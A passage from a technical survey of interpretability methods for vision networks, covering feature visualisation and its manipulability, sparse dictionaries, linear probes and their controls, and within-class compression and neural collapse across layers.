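| ViT-B | supervised | 86.0 |
| ViT-S | supervised | 80.3 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | images without labels | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | images without labels | 71.0 |

The last four are foundation models, large networks that people reuse for many tasks. All four scored below ViT-B, the supervised network of the same size, on click accuracy and description quality. Higher scores went with features confined to small regions (rank correlation 0.91), but not with better performance on image tasks. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, where their clicks were least accurate, so confidence is poor evidence that people understand a feature.

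Six networks is a small sample for such correlations. The researchers also chose features by their importance for ImageNet classification, which may favour networks trained with labels. Because participants saw all three kinds of explanation together, the study does not show which one helped.

### Synthetic images that hide what a unit does

Even a clear and convincing synthetic image can be wrong about a unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but yields a picture of a donut under activation maximisation. They took an existing feather unit with activation F and a donut unit with activation D, and trained a small classifier whose output E is 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. The circuit works like this:

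B = relu(D − kE), C = relu(F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C

With a large constant k, say 100, a photograph switches B off, so the new unit A equals F. During activation maximisation, E is 0, which switches C off, so A equals D and the search moves towards an image of a donut. The classifier can easily separate the search's images from photographs because the search starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph along the way.

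Geirhos and colleagues used this circuit to shuffle the pictures of all the class units in GoogLeNet, and the network's top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Their other method needs no classifier. Synthetic images often activate units far more than any photograph does, so the method adds a component that stays at zero throughout the range of activations that photographs produce. In one layer of ResNet-50, this made the pictures of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

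Both tricks require access to the weights, so they matter mainly to someone auditing a network that another party supplied. Geirhos and colleagues also compared activations layer by layer in an unmodified GoogLeNet to check whether a synthetic image for a class activates the same units as photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a synthetic cat were about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of other things were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

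Some of this difference is harmless, since a synthetic image can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. But the difference extends into middle layers, where units respond to more complex patterns. The check used only class units, so it does not show how large the difference is for units in other layers, such as layer 3.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the images that activate a unit most and least do not, in general, determine its responses to other images. For example, if two pixels range from 0 to 1, linear units with weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) both reach their maximum of 4 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0). But for the image (1, 0), the first gives 3 and the second gives 1. Comparing only images of a fixed length would distinguish these two units, as in the earlier example, but would not help with nonlinear units in general.

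The theorem rules out a guarantee, but synthetic images can still support useful guesses about what a unit responds to. The units that training produces are not arbitrary functions, and people who saw synthetic images predicted extreme responses well above chance. Their accuracy fell to near chance on less extreme photographs, a failure the theorem gives reason to fear. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore ideas but not to confirm them, and always alongside real examples, though a determined person can manipulate those too.

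Newer methods address part of the criticism. Samples from a diffusion model look more like photographs, so they should be harder for a classifier such as E to detect. These methods are still vulnerable to someone who knows which generator the auditor will use.

### Is a single unit the right thing to picture?

All these methods need a target, and a single unit may be a poor choice. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* examined the 256 filters in layer 5 of a network with AlexNet's design. It took each filter's strongest response in each image and measured how well that number alone identified each of 20 classes. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had filters that came close to responding strongly to every member of the class and to nothing else.

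The researchers then trained linear classifiers on growing sets of filters and counted how many filters each class needed to reach a given share of the performance with all 256.

| Class | Filters for 50% | Filters for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Bus | 10 | 40 |
| Sheep | 20 | 50 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

They added filters in order of their weight in the full classifier, so a better search might find smaller sets. Even so, a picture of one filter would show little about how layer 5 represents a sofa.

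One alternative is to visualise a direction, which is a weighted combination of units, instead of a single unit. In the toy layer of dogs and cats, neither unit separated the classes, but the difference between the two units' activations did. Activation maximisation and top photographs both work for a direction when f(x) is the weighted sum.

A sparse autoencoder is a common way to find such directions. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than there are units, and rebuilds each activation vector from only a few of them. Colin and colleagues used 7,680 directions for most of their networks and allowed 38 at a time. The motivation is superposition, the idea that a network may represent more features than it has units by letting features share units. A single unit would then respond to several unrelated things, while a direction in the dictionary would ideally respond to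 one. But the dictionary is a second trained model, and its directions depend on its size, sparsity and random starting point.

These dictionaries may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as sparse autoencoders do.

The result from Arora and colleagues concerns language models, so it may not carry over to convnets. Sparsity means that a few neurons account for a behaviour, but a person may still be unable to name what each one does. The result is also consistent with the filter counts above, because a filter may detect only wheels and recognising a bus may still take 40 filters. The 2014 experiment addressed only whether each class has one unit, which is a separate question from whether each unit has one meaning.

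### Which method for which question

| Question | Method | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| What do the strongest responses have in common? | Top photographs, about 20 or more | Features that merely occur together |
| How does the unit respond in general? | Photographs from the whole range of activations, with the values printed | A description that fits only the extremes |
| Which part of a photograph matters? | Patches, checked by occlusion | A crop that activates the unit much less than the full photograph |
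| What could excite the unit beyond the dataset? | Activation maximisation with several starting points and regularisers | Content that changes with the regulariser, or activations far above the natural range |
| How do natural images change as the activation rises? | Distribution matching | Content that comes from the generator, or samples that barely activate the unit |
| Does one unit represent a class? | Its responses to all images of that class and of others | Many images of the class that leave the unit inactive |
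| Do several units represent a feature together? | A learned dictionary, with the single units for comparison | Directions that disappear when the dictionary is retrained |

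## Measuring how class-discriminative each layer is

A picture of one unit shows little about how well the whole layer separates the classes, because recognising a class can take dozens of filters. To measure the layer, researchers train a new classifier on its activations and count the classifier's mistakes.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the trained network, so that nothing in the later steps can change its weights.
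2. Run labelled images through it and save one layer's activations for each image.
3. If the layer is very large, reduce the number of activations, for example by averaging each feature map over its positions.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the saved activations, with a penalty on large weights (regularisation). Set the strength of the penalty on images kept aside for this purpose.
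5. Measure accuracy on images that neither the classifier nor the network has seen.
6. Repeat with the same images for every layer, and plot accuracy against depth.

Alain and Bengio call the classifier a probe and compare it to a thermometer, since it takes a reading without affecting the network. For a layer with activations h, it computes

softmax(Wh + b),

where W has a row of weights for each class and b has a constant for each class. In the toy layer of dogs and cats, suppose the dog row is (1, 0), the cat row is (0, 1) and both constants are zero. The dog with activations (5, 3) then gets scores of 5 and 3, which softmax turns into an 88% probability of "dog".

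The probe has the same form as the network's own output layer and learns by minimising the same cross-entropy loss. Training it is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Other linear classifiers differ mainly in the loss. A linear support vector machine (SVM) also computes a weighted sum for each class, but its loss counts only images that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Ridge regression needs no search at all. *Norm or Direction?* (2026), a study of a recent type of vision network, uses the formula

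W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X has one row of activations per training example, Y contains 1 for the correct class and −1 for every other class, and λ sets the penalty. The study trains on ten images per class and tests on the full ImageNet validation set.

Saving the activations is worthwhile because training passes over them many times. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through a 50-layer residual network, but could read saved activations for 6,000 images per second from disk.

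### Zeiler and Fergus's results

Zeiler and Fergus applied this method to their ImageNet-trained network, using labelled images from two smaller collections, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, which have 101 and 256 object classes. They trained the classifiers on 30 images per class for Caltech-101 and 60 for Caltech-256. Because 44 Caltech-101 images and 243 Caltech-256 images also appeared in ImageNet, they first removed these from ImageNet and retrained the network.

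The table gives their accuracies in per cent.

| Layer | SVM, Caltech-101 | SVM, Caltech-256 | Softmax, Caltech-101 | Softmax, Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 ± 0.7 | 24.6 ± 0.4 | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | 66.2 ± 0.5 | 39.6 ± 0.3 | not reported | not reported |
| 3 | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 46.0 ± 0.3 | not reported | not reported |
| 4 | 76.6 ± 0.4 | 51.3 ± 0.1 | not reported | not reported |
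| 5 | 86.2 ± 0.8 | 65.6 ± 0.3 | 82.9 ± 0.4 | 65.7 ± 0.5 |
| 7 | 85.5 ± 0.4 | 71.7 ± 0.2 | 85.4 ± 0.4 | 72.6 ± 0.1 |

Even layer 1 features give far better accuracy than guessing, which would be right about 1% of the time on Caltech-101 and 0.4% on Caltech-256. When Zeiler and Fergus trained the whole network from scratch on Caltech images alone, it reached 46.5% on Caltech-101 and 38.8% on Caltech-256. An SVM trained on layer 2 features from the ImageNet network beat the first figure by a wide margin and roughly matched the second.

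Accuracy improves with depth on Caltech-256, but on Caltech-101 the result depends on the classifier. From layer 5 to layer 7 on Caltech-101, the softmax classifier's accuracy rises by 2.5 points, while the SVM's falls by 0.7 points, which is within the margins of error. The highest score in the Caltech-101 column belongs to layer 5. The text's description of "a steady improvement" on both datasets, with the best results from using all the layers, therefore holds for Caltech-256 but not for the SVM on Caltech-101. The claim in the table's caption is more cautious, that higher layers "generally" produce more discriminative features.

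Differences of a point or so are hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the paper, a softmax classifier on layer 7, trained on the same number of images, scores 86.5% on Caltech-101 and 74.2% on Caltech-256. These figures are 1.1 and 1.6 points higher than those in the table, and the paper does not explain why.

Among the later layers, accuracy improves most from layer 4 to layer 5, by 9.6 points on Caltech-101 and 14.3 on Caltech-256. Layer 5 ends with max pooling, which layers 3 and 4 lack. If the classifier received the pooled activations, as layer 6 does, some of this improvement may come from pooling's tolerance to small shifts rather than from better filters.

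The table also omits layer 6. Donahue, Jia and colleagues tested that layer in *DeCAF* (2013) on Caltech-101, using their own close copy of AlexNet and again 30 training images per class. Some of their classifiers used dropout, which sets a random half of the activations to zero at each training step.

| Classifier | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 63.3 ± 6.6 | 84.3 ± 1.6 | 84.9 ± 0.6 |
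| Logistic regression with dropout | not reported | 86.1 ± 0.8 | 85.7 ± 0.6 |
| SVM | 77.1 ± 1.1 | 84.8 ± 1.2 | 83.2 ± 1.2 |
| SVM with dropout | not reported | 86.9 ± 0.7 | 85.5 ± 0.9 |

Three of the four classifiers scored slightly higher with layer 6 than with layer 7, so a complete version of the 2013 table might well have peaked before the last hidden layer on Caltech-101. With layer 5, an SVM scored 86.2% in one study and 77.1% in the other, a large gap for networks with such similar designs. Differences in how the two groups prepared the activations or set the penalty may be partly responsible. Donahue and colleagues did not test layers 1 to 4 because they thought these were unlikely to contain richer information about meaning.

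Together, the two studies give strong evidence that accuracy rises from the early layers to the late ones, but they do not establish how layers 5, 6 and 7 rank.

### Probes throughout a 50-layer network

Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50 after each of its 16 blocks. Unlike Zeiler and Fergus, they used the 1,000 ImageNet classes that the network had learned to predict. They averaged each feature map over its positions, so the probe received one number per map.

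| Position in the network | Numbers given to the probe | Share of validation images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1 to 3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| Blocks 4 to 7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| Blocks 8 to 13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| Blocks 14 to 16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

The error falls at every step except from block 7 to block 8, where it rises by 0.01. Because the figures are rounded to two decimals, the true rise could be almost zero.

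The probe's input also gets wider with depth, but this is not the main reason the error falls. A wider input gives a linear classifier more features for separating the classes, which could lower the error even if the deeper features were no better. But blocks within a group have the same width, and 0.53 of the 0.63 fall in error from block 1 to block 16 occurs within groups. Of the three steps where the width doubles, only the last brings a large improvement (0.10).

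Probes can also reveal faults that don't show up in final accuracy. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately excessive network with 128 fully connected layers to classify handwritten digits, and added a connection that let the input skip the first 64 layers. The network learned the task, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through those layers.

### An earlier measurement with kernels

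Before either of these studies, Montavon, Braun and Müller, in *Layer-wise analysis of deep networks with Gaussian kernels*, had asked how complex a classifier must be to solve the task from each layer. A layer is good by their measure if a simple classifier is accurate on it. They worked as follows:

1. Pass a set of labelled images through the first l layers.
2. For every pair of images i and j, compute the similarity exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for distant ones.
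3. Find the main patterns of variation in this table of similarities (its leading principal components) and keep the first d.
4. Train a linear model to predict the class from these d components, and record its error, e(d).
5. Repeat for several values of σ, keeping the best for each d, and then for every layer.

This gives a curve for each layer instead of a single score. In networks trained on handwritten digits, each layer's curve was lower than the previous layer's, so later layers allowed simpler and more accurate classifiers.

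Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, extended the analysis to small photographs and described how a layer may concentrate class information in its first few components but lose some of it altogether. Its curve is then lower than the previous layer's for small d and higher for large d. A single score would hide this, because the layer would appear better than the previous one if tested only with simple classifiers and worse if tested only with complex ones.

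Their networks also differed in where the improvement occurred. On digits, a convnet separated the classes mostly in its last layers, while a fully connected network began separating them in its first. On photographs, the fully connected network separated them mostly in the last layer, while in the convnet the separation was spread over more layers. The shape of the curve depends on both the architecture and the task, and some networks and tasks do not follow the upward trend at all.

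### How later layers can do better with no more information

The data processing inequality, by which later layers cannot add information, seems at first to rule out these results. Let C be the class, hₖ the activations of layer k, and I the mutual information, which is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another on average. The inequality then reads

I(C; hₖ₊₁) ≤ I(C; hₖ).

It applies only if the network computes layer k + 1 from layer k alone. In the 128-layer network, later layers received the input by another route, so they could do better than the unused layers.

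A small example shows how the class can nevertheless become easier to read. Suppose half the images show cats and half show dogs, and a unit's value before the ReLU, x, is −2 for half the cats, 2 for the other half and 0 for every dog. No single threshold on x separates the two classes, because the dogs lie between two groups of cats. If the next layer computes relu(x) and relu(−x), and a further unit adds them, the sum is 2 for every cat and 0 for every dog, so a threshold at 1 classifies every image correctly.

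The sum carries 1 bit of information and x carries 1.5, because the sum no longer distinguishes the two groups of cats. Both contain the full 1 bit about the class, but a linear classifier can use it only when given the sum.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this idea into a quantity. They choose a family V of decoders, such as all linear classifiers, and define the usable information in h about the class as

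I_V(h → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | h).

The loss is −log₂ of the probability given to the true class. The first term is the lowest average loss that any decoder in V can achieve without h, and the second is the lowest given h. In the example, a decoder with no input does best by giving each class 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. A linear probe given x can do no better, so x holds 0 bits of linearly usable information. With the sum, the probe's loss can come as close to zero as we like, so the usable information is 1 bit.

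Accuracy is a different score, since a threshold at 1 on x would classify three quarters of the images correctly even though x has no usable information by this definition. The penalty for the classifier's confident mistakes would be at least as large as the gain from its correct answers.

Xu and colleagues give the example of encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information in the ordinary sense, but a reader can use only the plain text, so decryption creates usable information. If V includes every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information and the inequality applies again. So the claim that layer 5 contains more information about the class than layer 2 is false in the ordinary sense, but may be true for a stated family of decoders.

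The definition also gives a more detailed score than the percentage of correct answers. With 1,000 equally common classes, the first term is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so a probe with an average loss of 4 bits on unseen images would indicate about 6 bits of usable information.

Only some parts of a layer can create linearly usable information. If a layer computes Mx + c, a linear classifier on its output computes

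W(Mx + c) + b = (WM)x + (Wc + b),

which is itself a linear classifier on x. Whatever the best linear classifier can do after a linear step, it could already do before it. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, prove the matching result that a linear step that loses nothing leaves separability exactly unchanged. The improvement must therefore come from nonlinear steps such as ReLUs and max pooling. The linear filters still matter, because they determine what the next ReLU removes.

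A probe's measured accuracy can still improve after a purely linear step, because the probe learns from limited data. The step may shrink directions that are irrelevant to the class, which makes the useful ones easier to find with few examples.

### What can distort the curve

Layers differ in size. In the Zeiler and Fergus network, layer 1 outputs 290,400 numbers and layer 7 only 4,096. Zeiler and Fergus do not say whether they reduced the larger layers before training the SVMs. Extra width can help the classifier by giving it more features, or hurt it by making it easier to overfit the training images.

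Every method of equalising the widths has a drawback. For Inception v3, Alain and Bengio gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations, which was a quarter of a layer with 4,000 activations but only about 0.2% of one with 426,320. They concluded that there was no simple "fair" solution, although 13 of their 17 probes were at layers with more than 100,000 activations and so were roughly comparable.

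Averaging a feature map over positions can hide differences between classes. Suppose a map detects vertical edges in the left and right halves of an image, and one class produces (1, 0) while another produces (0, 1). These are easy to tell apart, but both average to 0.5. Early layers probably lose most from averaging, because it is hard to identify an object from its edges without knowing where they lie relative to each other. A map that responds to dog faces remains useful after averaging because the position of the face matters less.

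The extreme case is the input to ResNet-50, where the probe received only the image's average red, green and blue values. Its 99% error, compared with 99.9% for guessing, shows that average colour carries little information about the class. This error does not measure how well a linear classifier could do with all 150,528 pixel values.

Alternatively, the probe can learn which positions matter. An attentive probe scores each position by how well it matches a learned vector, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average. *SpaRRTa* (2026), a test of how well vision models represent spatial relations, uses attentive probes because they can recover local information that plain averaging loses. *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) cites a 17% improvement on a video benchmark when an attentive probe replaced plain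 averaging. But an attentive probe is not linear in the activations, so its results belong on a separate curve.

Caltech-101 provides only about 3,000 training images at 30 per class. A linear classifier on the 9,216 activations of layer 5 must learn more than 900,000 weights from them, so the penalty and the loss function strongly affect the result. Donahue and colleagues got 63.3% accuracy on layer 5 with logistic regression and 77.1% with an SVM. On layers 6 and 7, which have fewer than half as many activations, the two classifiers were within 2 points of each other.

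Xu and colleagues give a bound on this kind of error, the gap between estimated and true usable information. The bound grows with the complexity of the decoder family and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as many images. A fair comparison should therefore use a penalty tuned separately for each layer, and repeat the measurement with more training images to see whether the ranking of the layers changes.

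A more powerful probe reduces the difference in accuracy between early and late layers. With enough data, a probe with as many layers as the rest of the network could learn the remaining steps itself and score about as well on an early layer as on a late one. Its success would show little about the early layer except that it still contained the class information.

A linear probe avoids this, but it can also miss information that a slightly stronger classifier would find easily, as it did with x in the example above. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect test questions in a language model's training data, concludes that a probe's failure to find a property is weak evidence that the property is absent. A failure shows only that a linear classifier could not read the property at that point in the network.

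### Controls

**Random weights.** A probe on an untrained network shows how much of the score comes from the architecture and the probe itself. Alain and Bengio tested this with a small convnet for handwritten digits. The error fell from 8% for a probe on the pixels to 2% for a probe on the last layers, and most of this improvement came from the first ReLU. That fits the argument about linear steps, since random filters cannot help a linear classifier until a nonlinearity follows them.

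Someone who measured only a trained network could easily credit that fall in error to learning. But the untrained baseline varies a great deal with the task and architecture. When Alain and Bengio probed Inception v3 on ImageNet, every probe had an error of about 100% at the start of training. In the first kernel study, the first layers of an untrained convnet made the digits slightly easier to classify, while each layer of an untrained fully connected network made them harder. The control therefore needs the same architecture, images and probe as the main measurement, and the most informative plot shows the trained and untrained curves together.

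Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*, ran a similar control without training a probe. They took the activations of two classes and joined all the points into a single network of links with the smallest possible total length. They then counted the links, S, that connect points of different classes. With n images in each class, the separation is

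H = 1 − S/n.

With 12 images per class, 11 mixed links give a score of 0.08, meaning the classes are thoroughly mixed, and one mixed link gives 0.92. The measure uses only distances between images, so it works for layers of any width without adjustment. In an untrained convnet, separation stayed almost the same from the input until the last layer, which reduced 512 numbers to 10 and lowered separation.

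This measure can also disagree with a linear probe. In the trained network, the last fully connected layer raised the separation considerably, although that layer is linear and so cannot make the best linear classifier more accurate. The layer can bring images of the same class closer together by discarding other differences between them. Published curves that measure distances are therefore not directly comparable with curves that measure classifier accuracy.

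**Shuffled labels** can refer to two different controls. The first trains the network on shuffled labels, as Waagen and colleagues did with CIFAR-10. In the last two layers, the meaningless classes went from mixed to almost perfectly separated on the training images. On unseen images, no layer consistently improved the separation.

A curve that rises with depth on the network's own training images may therefore show only memorisation. The first kernel study avoided this problem by using images that the networks had not been trained on, but the 2011 version analysed the same 10,000 images it had used to train them. Its cross-validation fitted and tested the linear model on different images, but the network had been trained on all of them.

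Testing on new images removes most of this problem, but a smaller one remains if the probe is trained on the network's training images. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that estimates of usable information assume the decoder is fitted and tested on data from the same distribution. A network may represent memorised images differently from new ones, so it is safer to train the probe on images new to the network too.

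The second control keeps the network unchanged and shuffles the labels given to the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed it for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to name each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. They call the difference between the probe's accuracy on the two tasks selectivity.

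| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The stronger probe was 0.1 points better at the real task and more than 20 points better at memorising. Ranking two layers by selectivity can also reverse their order by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the word itself is easier to identify from layer 1.

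The method needs some adjustment for images. The same word occurs many times, so a probe can memorise its tag in training and reuse it in the test. A photograph normally occurs only once, so with shuffled labels every probe should do no better than guessing on new photographs. If one does better, some test images have probably leaked into the training set. To measure a probe's capacity to memorise, one can instead use its accuracy on the training images or on different crops of them.

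*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity because the control task, unlike the real task, is ideally solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes' accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when they received activations from a random network instead of a trained one. This contradicts the assumption that success on the control task depends only on the probe. Selectivity is therefore better used to warn about strong probes than to rank layers.

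The simplest way to check whether a result depends on the classifier is to draw the curve with more than one, such as an SVM, a softmax probe and a small network with one hidden layer. If all of them rank two layers in the same order, that order is unlikely to depend on the classifier. On the Caltech datasets, they would probably all give the same order for layers 4 and 5 of a network like AlexNet. But Zeiler and Fergus's two classifiers gave opposite orders for layers 5 and 7 on Caltech-101.

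Hewitt and Liang found that limiting a stronger probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout did not reliably make the probe more selective. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews this work and notes that linear probes tend to be more selective than nonlinear ones.

Even a result that passes every control shows only how well a new classifier can tell the classes apart using a layer's features. The network's own later layers may not use the same information.

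## When discriminability rises with depth, and when it levels off or falls

Zeiler and Fergus's claim that higher layers are more discriminative holds best when a network is trained with labels and each layer is tested with a linear classifier on new images of the same kind and from the same classes. Under these narrow conditions, later layers usually score higher than earlier ones. Alain and Bengio found under them that the classifiers' error fell at almost every block of ResNet-50. Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, found the same trend in a ResNet-50 that they trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Changing the classes, the images, the training labels or the number of layers can flatten the curve or turn it downwards.

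### Why training with labels produces a rise

The output layer of a classifier is a linear classifier on the last hidden layer. The network can classify all its training images correctly only if their classes are linearly separable in that hidden layer, so lowering the loss pushes the layer to separate them. A linear classifier does badly on the raw pixels of photographs, so the hidden layers have to make the classes easier to separate.

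Discriminability is likely to rise gradually with depth, though not necessarily at every layer. One layer can do only so much with a single set of filters and a single ReLU. Gradient descent also adjusts all the layers at once to reduce the same loss, and an early layer that makes the classes a little easier to separate helps every layer after it. In principle, though, the last few layers could do all the separating.

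After the network classifies every training image correctly, it can still lower its loss by moving the classes further apart relative to their spread, because cross-entropy never quite reaches zero. For example, raising the probability of the true class from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the loss from about 0.01 to 0.001. Once a probe's accuracy reaches 100%, it can't show this further separation.

### Spread within classes and distance between them

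Two quantities describe this further separation. Within-class variability is the average squared distance between an image's activations and the mean of its class. Between-class variability is the average squared distance between the class means and the overall mean. With Σ_W and Σ_B for the two covariance matrices, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, their ratio is

Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B).

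A low ratio means tight classes that are far apart. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) uses a related measure, the Fisher ratio, which has the distance between classes in the numerator, so it rises as the classes separate. A network can improve either measure by moving the class means apart without spreading the classes, or by shrinking each class around its mean.

To illustrate the second way with the toy layer of dogs and cats, suppose two further layers each halve the spread within each class and leave the class means unchanged.

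| Layer | Dogs | Cats | Within | Between | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1), (5, 3), (7, 5) | (1, 3), (3, 5), (5, 7) | 5.33 | 2 | 2.67 |
| B | (4, 2), (5, 3), (6, 4) | (2, 4), (3, 5), (4, 6) | 1.33 | 2 | 0.67 |
| C | (4.5, 2.5), (5, 3), (5.5, 3.5) | (2.5, 4.5), (3, 5), (3.5, 5.5) | 0.33 | 2 | 0.17 |

In layer A, the dogs' mean is (5, 3) and the overall mean is (4, 4). The three dogs lie at squared distances of 8, 0 and 8 from their mean, averaging 5.33, and the cats have the same average. Each class mean lies at a squared distance of 2 from the overall mean.

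The ratio falls by a factor of four at each step, but the first activation minus the second stays at +2 for every dog and −2 for every cat, so a linear classifier can label every animal correctly throughout. A falling ratio and a rising probe accuracy are different findings, although researchers describe both as the classes "separating".

### Neural collapse and the separation laws

In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described what happens in the last hidden layer when training continues long after the training error has reached zero. They called it neural collapse. Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, list its four properties:

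- The activations of each class shrink towards their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread evenly apart.
- The output layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's decision becomes the same as picking the class with the nearest mean.

The means of C classes are "evenly apart" when the cosine of the angle between any two of them is −1/(C − 1). Two means then point in opposite directions, three are 120° apart, and ten are about 96° apart.

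Neural collapse describes the end of the network. Hangfeng He and Weijie Su studied all the layers in *A law of data separation in deep learning* (2023). According to *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023), they found that a measure of separation falls geometrically with depth in trained networks that have more parameters than they need. Each layer multiplies the measure by roughly the same factor, as in the toy table, so a plot of its logarithm against depth is close to a straight line. He and Su observed this pattern in ordinary nonlinear networks but did not explain it.

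The explanations so far are for simplified networks, mostly deep linear ones, which have many layers but no ReLUs. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) derives that the ratio falls by at least a constant factor per layer. It calls this geometric decay a "linear rate", a term from optimisation. It also plots the ratio for trained networks with and without ReLUs, next to a straight line fitted to its logarithm. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* proves a similar result for within-class spread, under assumptions about the inputs and the trained weights.

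Gawade and colleagues calculate the rate from the data and the architecture. For a deep linear network with L hidden layers of N units each, the ratio after layer l is

ratio(l) = ratio(0) × qˡ, where q ≈ 1 − r/N,

and r depends on the data, the architecture and the assumed size of the weights. Over the whole network, the ratio shrinks to about e^(−rL/N) of its starting value. Suppose r is 16. In a network with 16 layers of 256 units, each layer lowers the ratio by about 6%, which leaves 37% of it at the end. With 32 layers of 512 units, each layer lowers it by only about 3%, but the final result is the same, because in wide networks r also depends on depth and width only through L/N. A deeper network compresses the classes more in total, and a wider one compresses them less at each layer.

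The law is exact only within their theory, which assumes that the table of similarities between training images stays the same if one swaps two images of a class or two whole classes. Real samples do not have this symmetry. The assumption also makes the second and third properties of neural collapse hold perfectly from the start, so the law describes only how classes shrink. When Gawade and colleagues trained 16-layer networks on four artificial classes, the ratio decreased slowly in the first layers and then by the predicted factor. In a small nonlinear network, the deeper layers collapsed more strongly than the theory predicted.

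Linear layers cannot improve the best linear classifier, so these proofs explain compression but not the rise in probe accuracy with depth. The toy table shows the difference between the two, since each of its steps is a linear map plus a constant.

Depth can even work against neural collapse. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) study a simplified model that replaces the early layers with freely trainable features, followed by L linear layers. They prove that neural collapse is a local optimum but not a global one when L is 2 with at least six classes, or when L is at least 3 with at least four classes. Arrangements that use fewer dimensions do better because they produce larger class scores from weights of the same size. If an arrangement uses k dimensions equally, the scores scale as k^(−L/2). With ten classes and L = 4, neural collapse uses nine dimensions,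 so the scaling factor is 1/81. An arrangement in two dimensions has a factor of 1/4, about 20 times as large.

In two dimensions, the ten class means sit around a circle only 36° apart, so the network becomes more confident but its classes are closer together in angle. Garrod and colleagues suggest such a network may generalise worse. They also prove that random starting weights push wide networks towards neural collapse early in training, which may be why collapse is so common in practice.

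### Separable classes without clusters

A hyperplane can divide one continuous cloud of points, so classes may be linearly separable long before they form separate clusters. Doimo's doctoral thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), compared linear separability with clustering in ResNet-152. Doimo ran 90,000 ImageNet images from 300 classes through the trained network, trained linear probes on five sixths of them, and tested the probes on the rest. Doimo also used a clustering program to search each layer for dense groups of activations without using the labels. The adjusted Rand index measured how well these groups matched the true classes, with 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one.

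Probe accuracy for the 300 classes rose almost linearly with depth and peaked only at the end of the network. The clusters appeared much more suddenly. The index stayed near zero until about layer 142 and then climbed to 0.55. The share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours that belonged to its class rose just as abruptly, averaging 20% at layer 145, 50% at layer 148 and 70% at layer 151.

The depth at which accuracy levels off also depends on how fine the classes are. When the probes distinguished only animals from objects, accuracy levelled off around layer 124, long before it did for the 300 classes. Someone who tested only the coarse distinction would conclude that the last 28 layers contributed nothing.

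Doimo used 300 images per class, but ImageNet's validation set has only 50 per class, so the network had probably trained on most of the images. That could make the late layers look more discriminative than they would on new photographs.

This abrupt change seems to conflict with the steady decrease that He and Su reported. Part of the difference must come from the measures, because images' nearest neighbours can change suddenly even while the ratio shrinks steadily. Doimo suggests that the difficulty of the data also contributes. In a ResNet-152 trained on CIFAR-10, neighbours began to share a class around layer 34.

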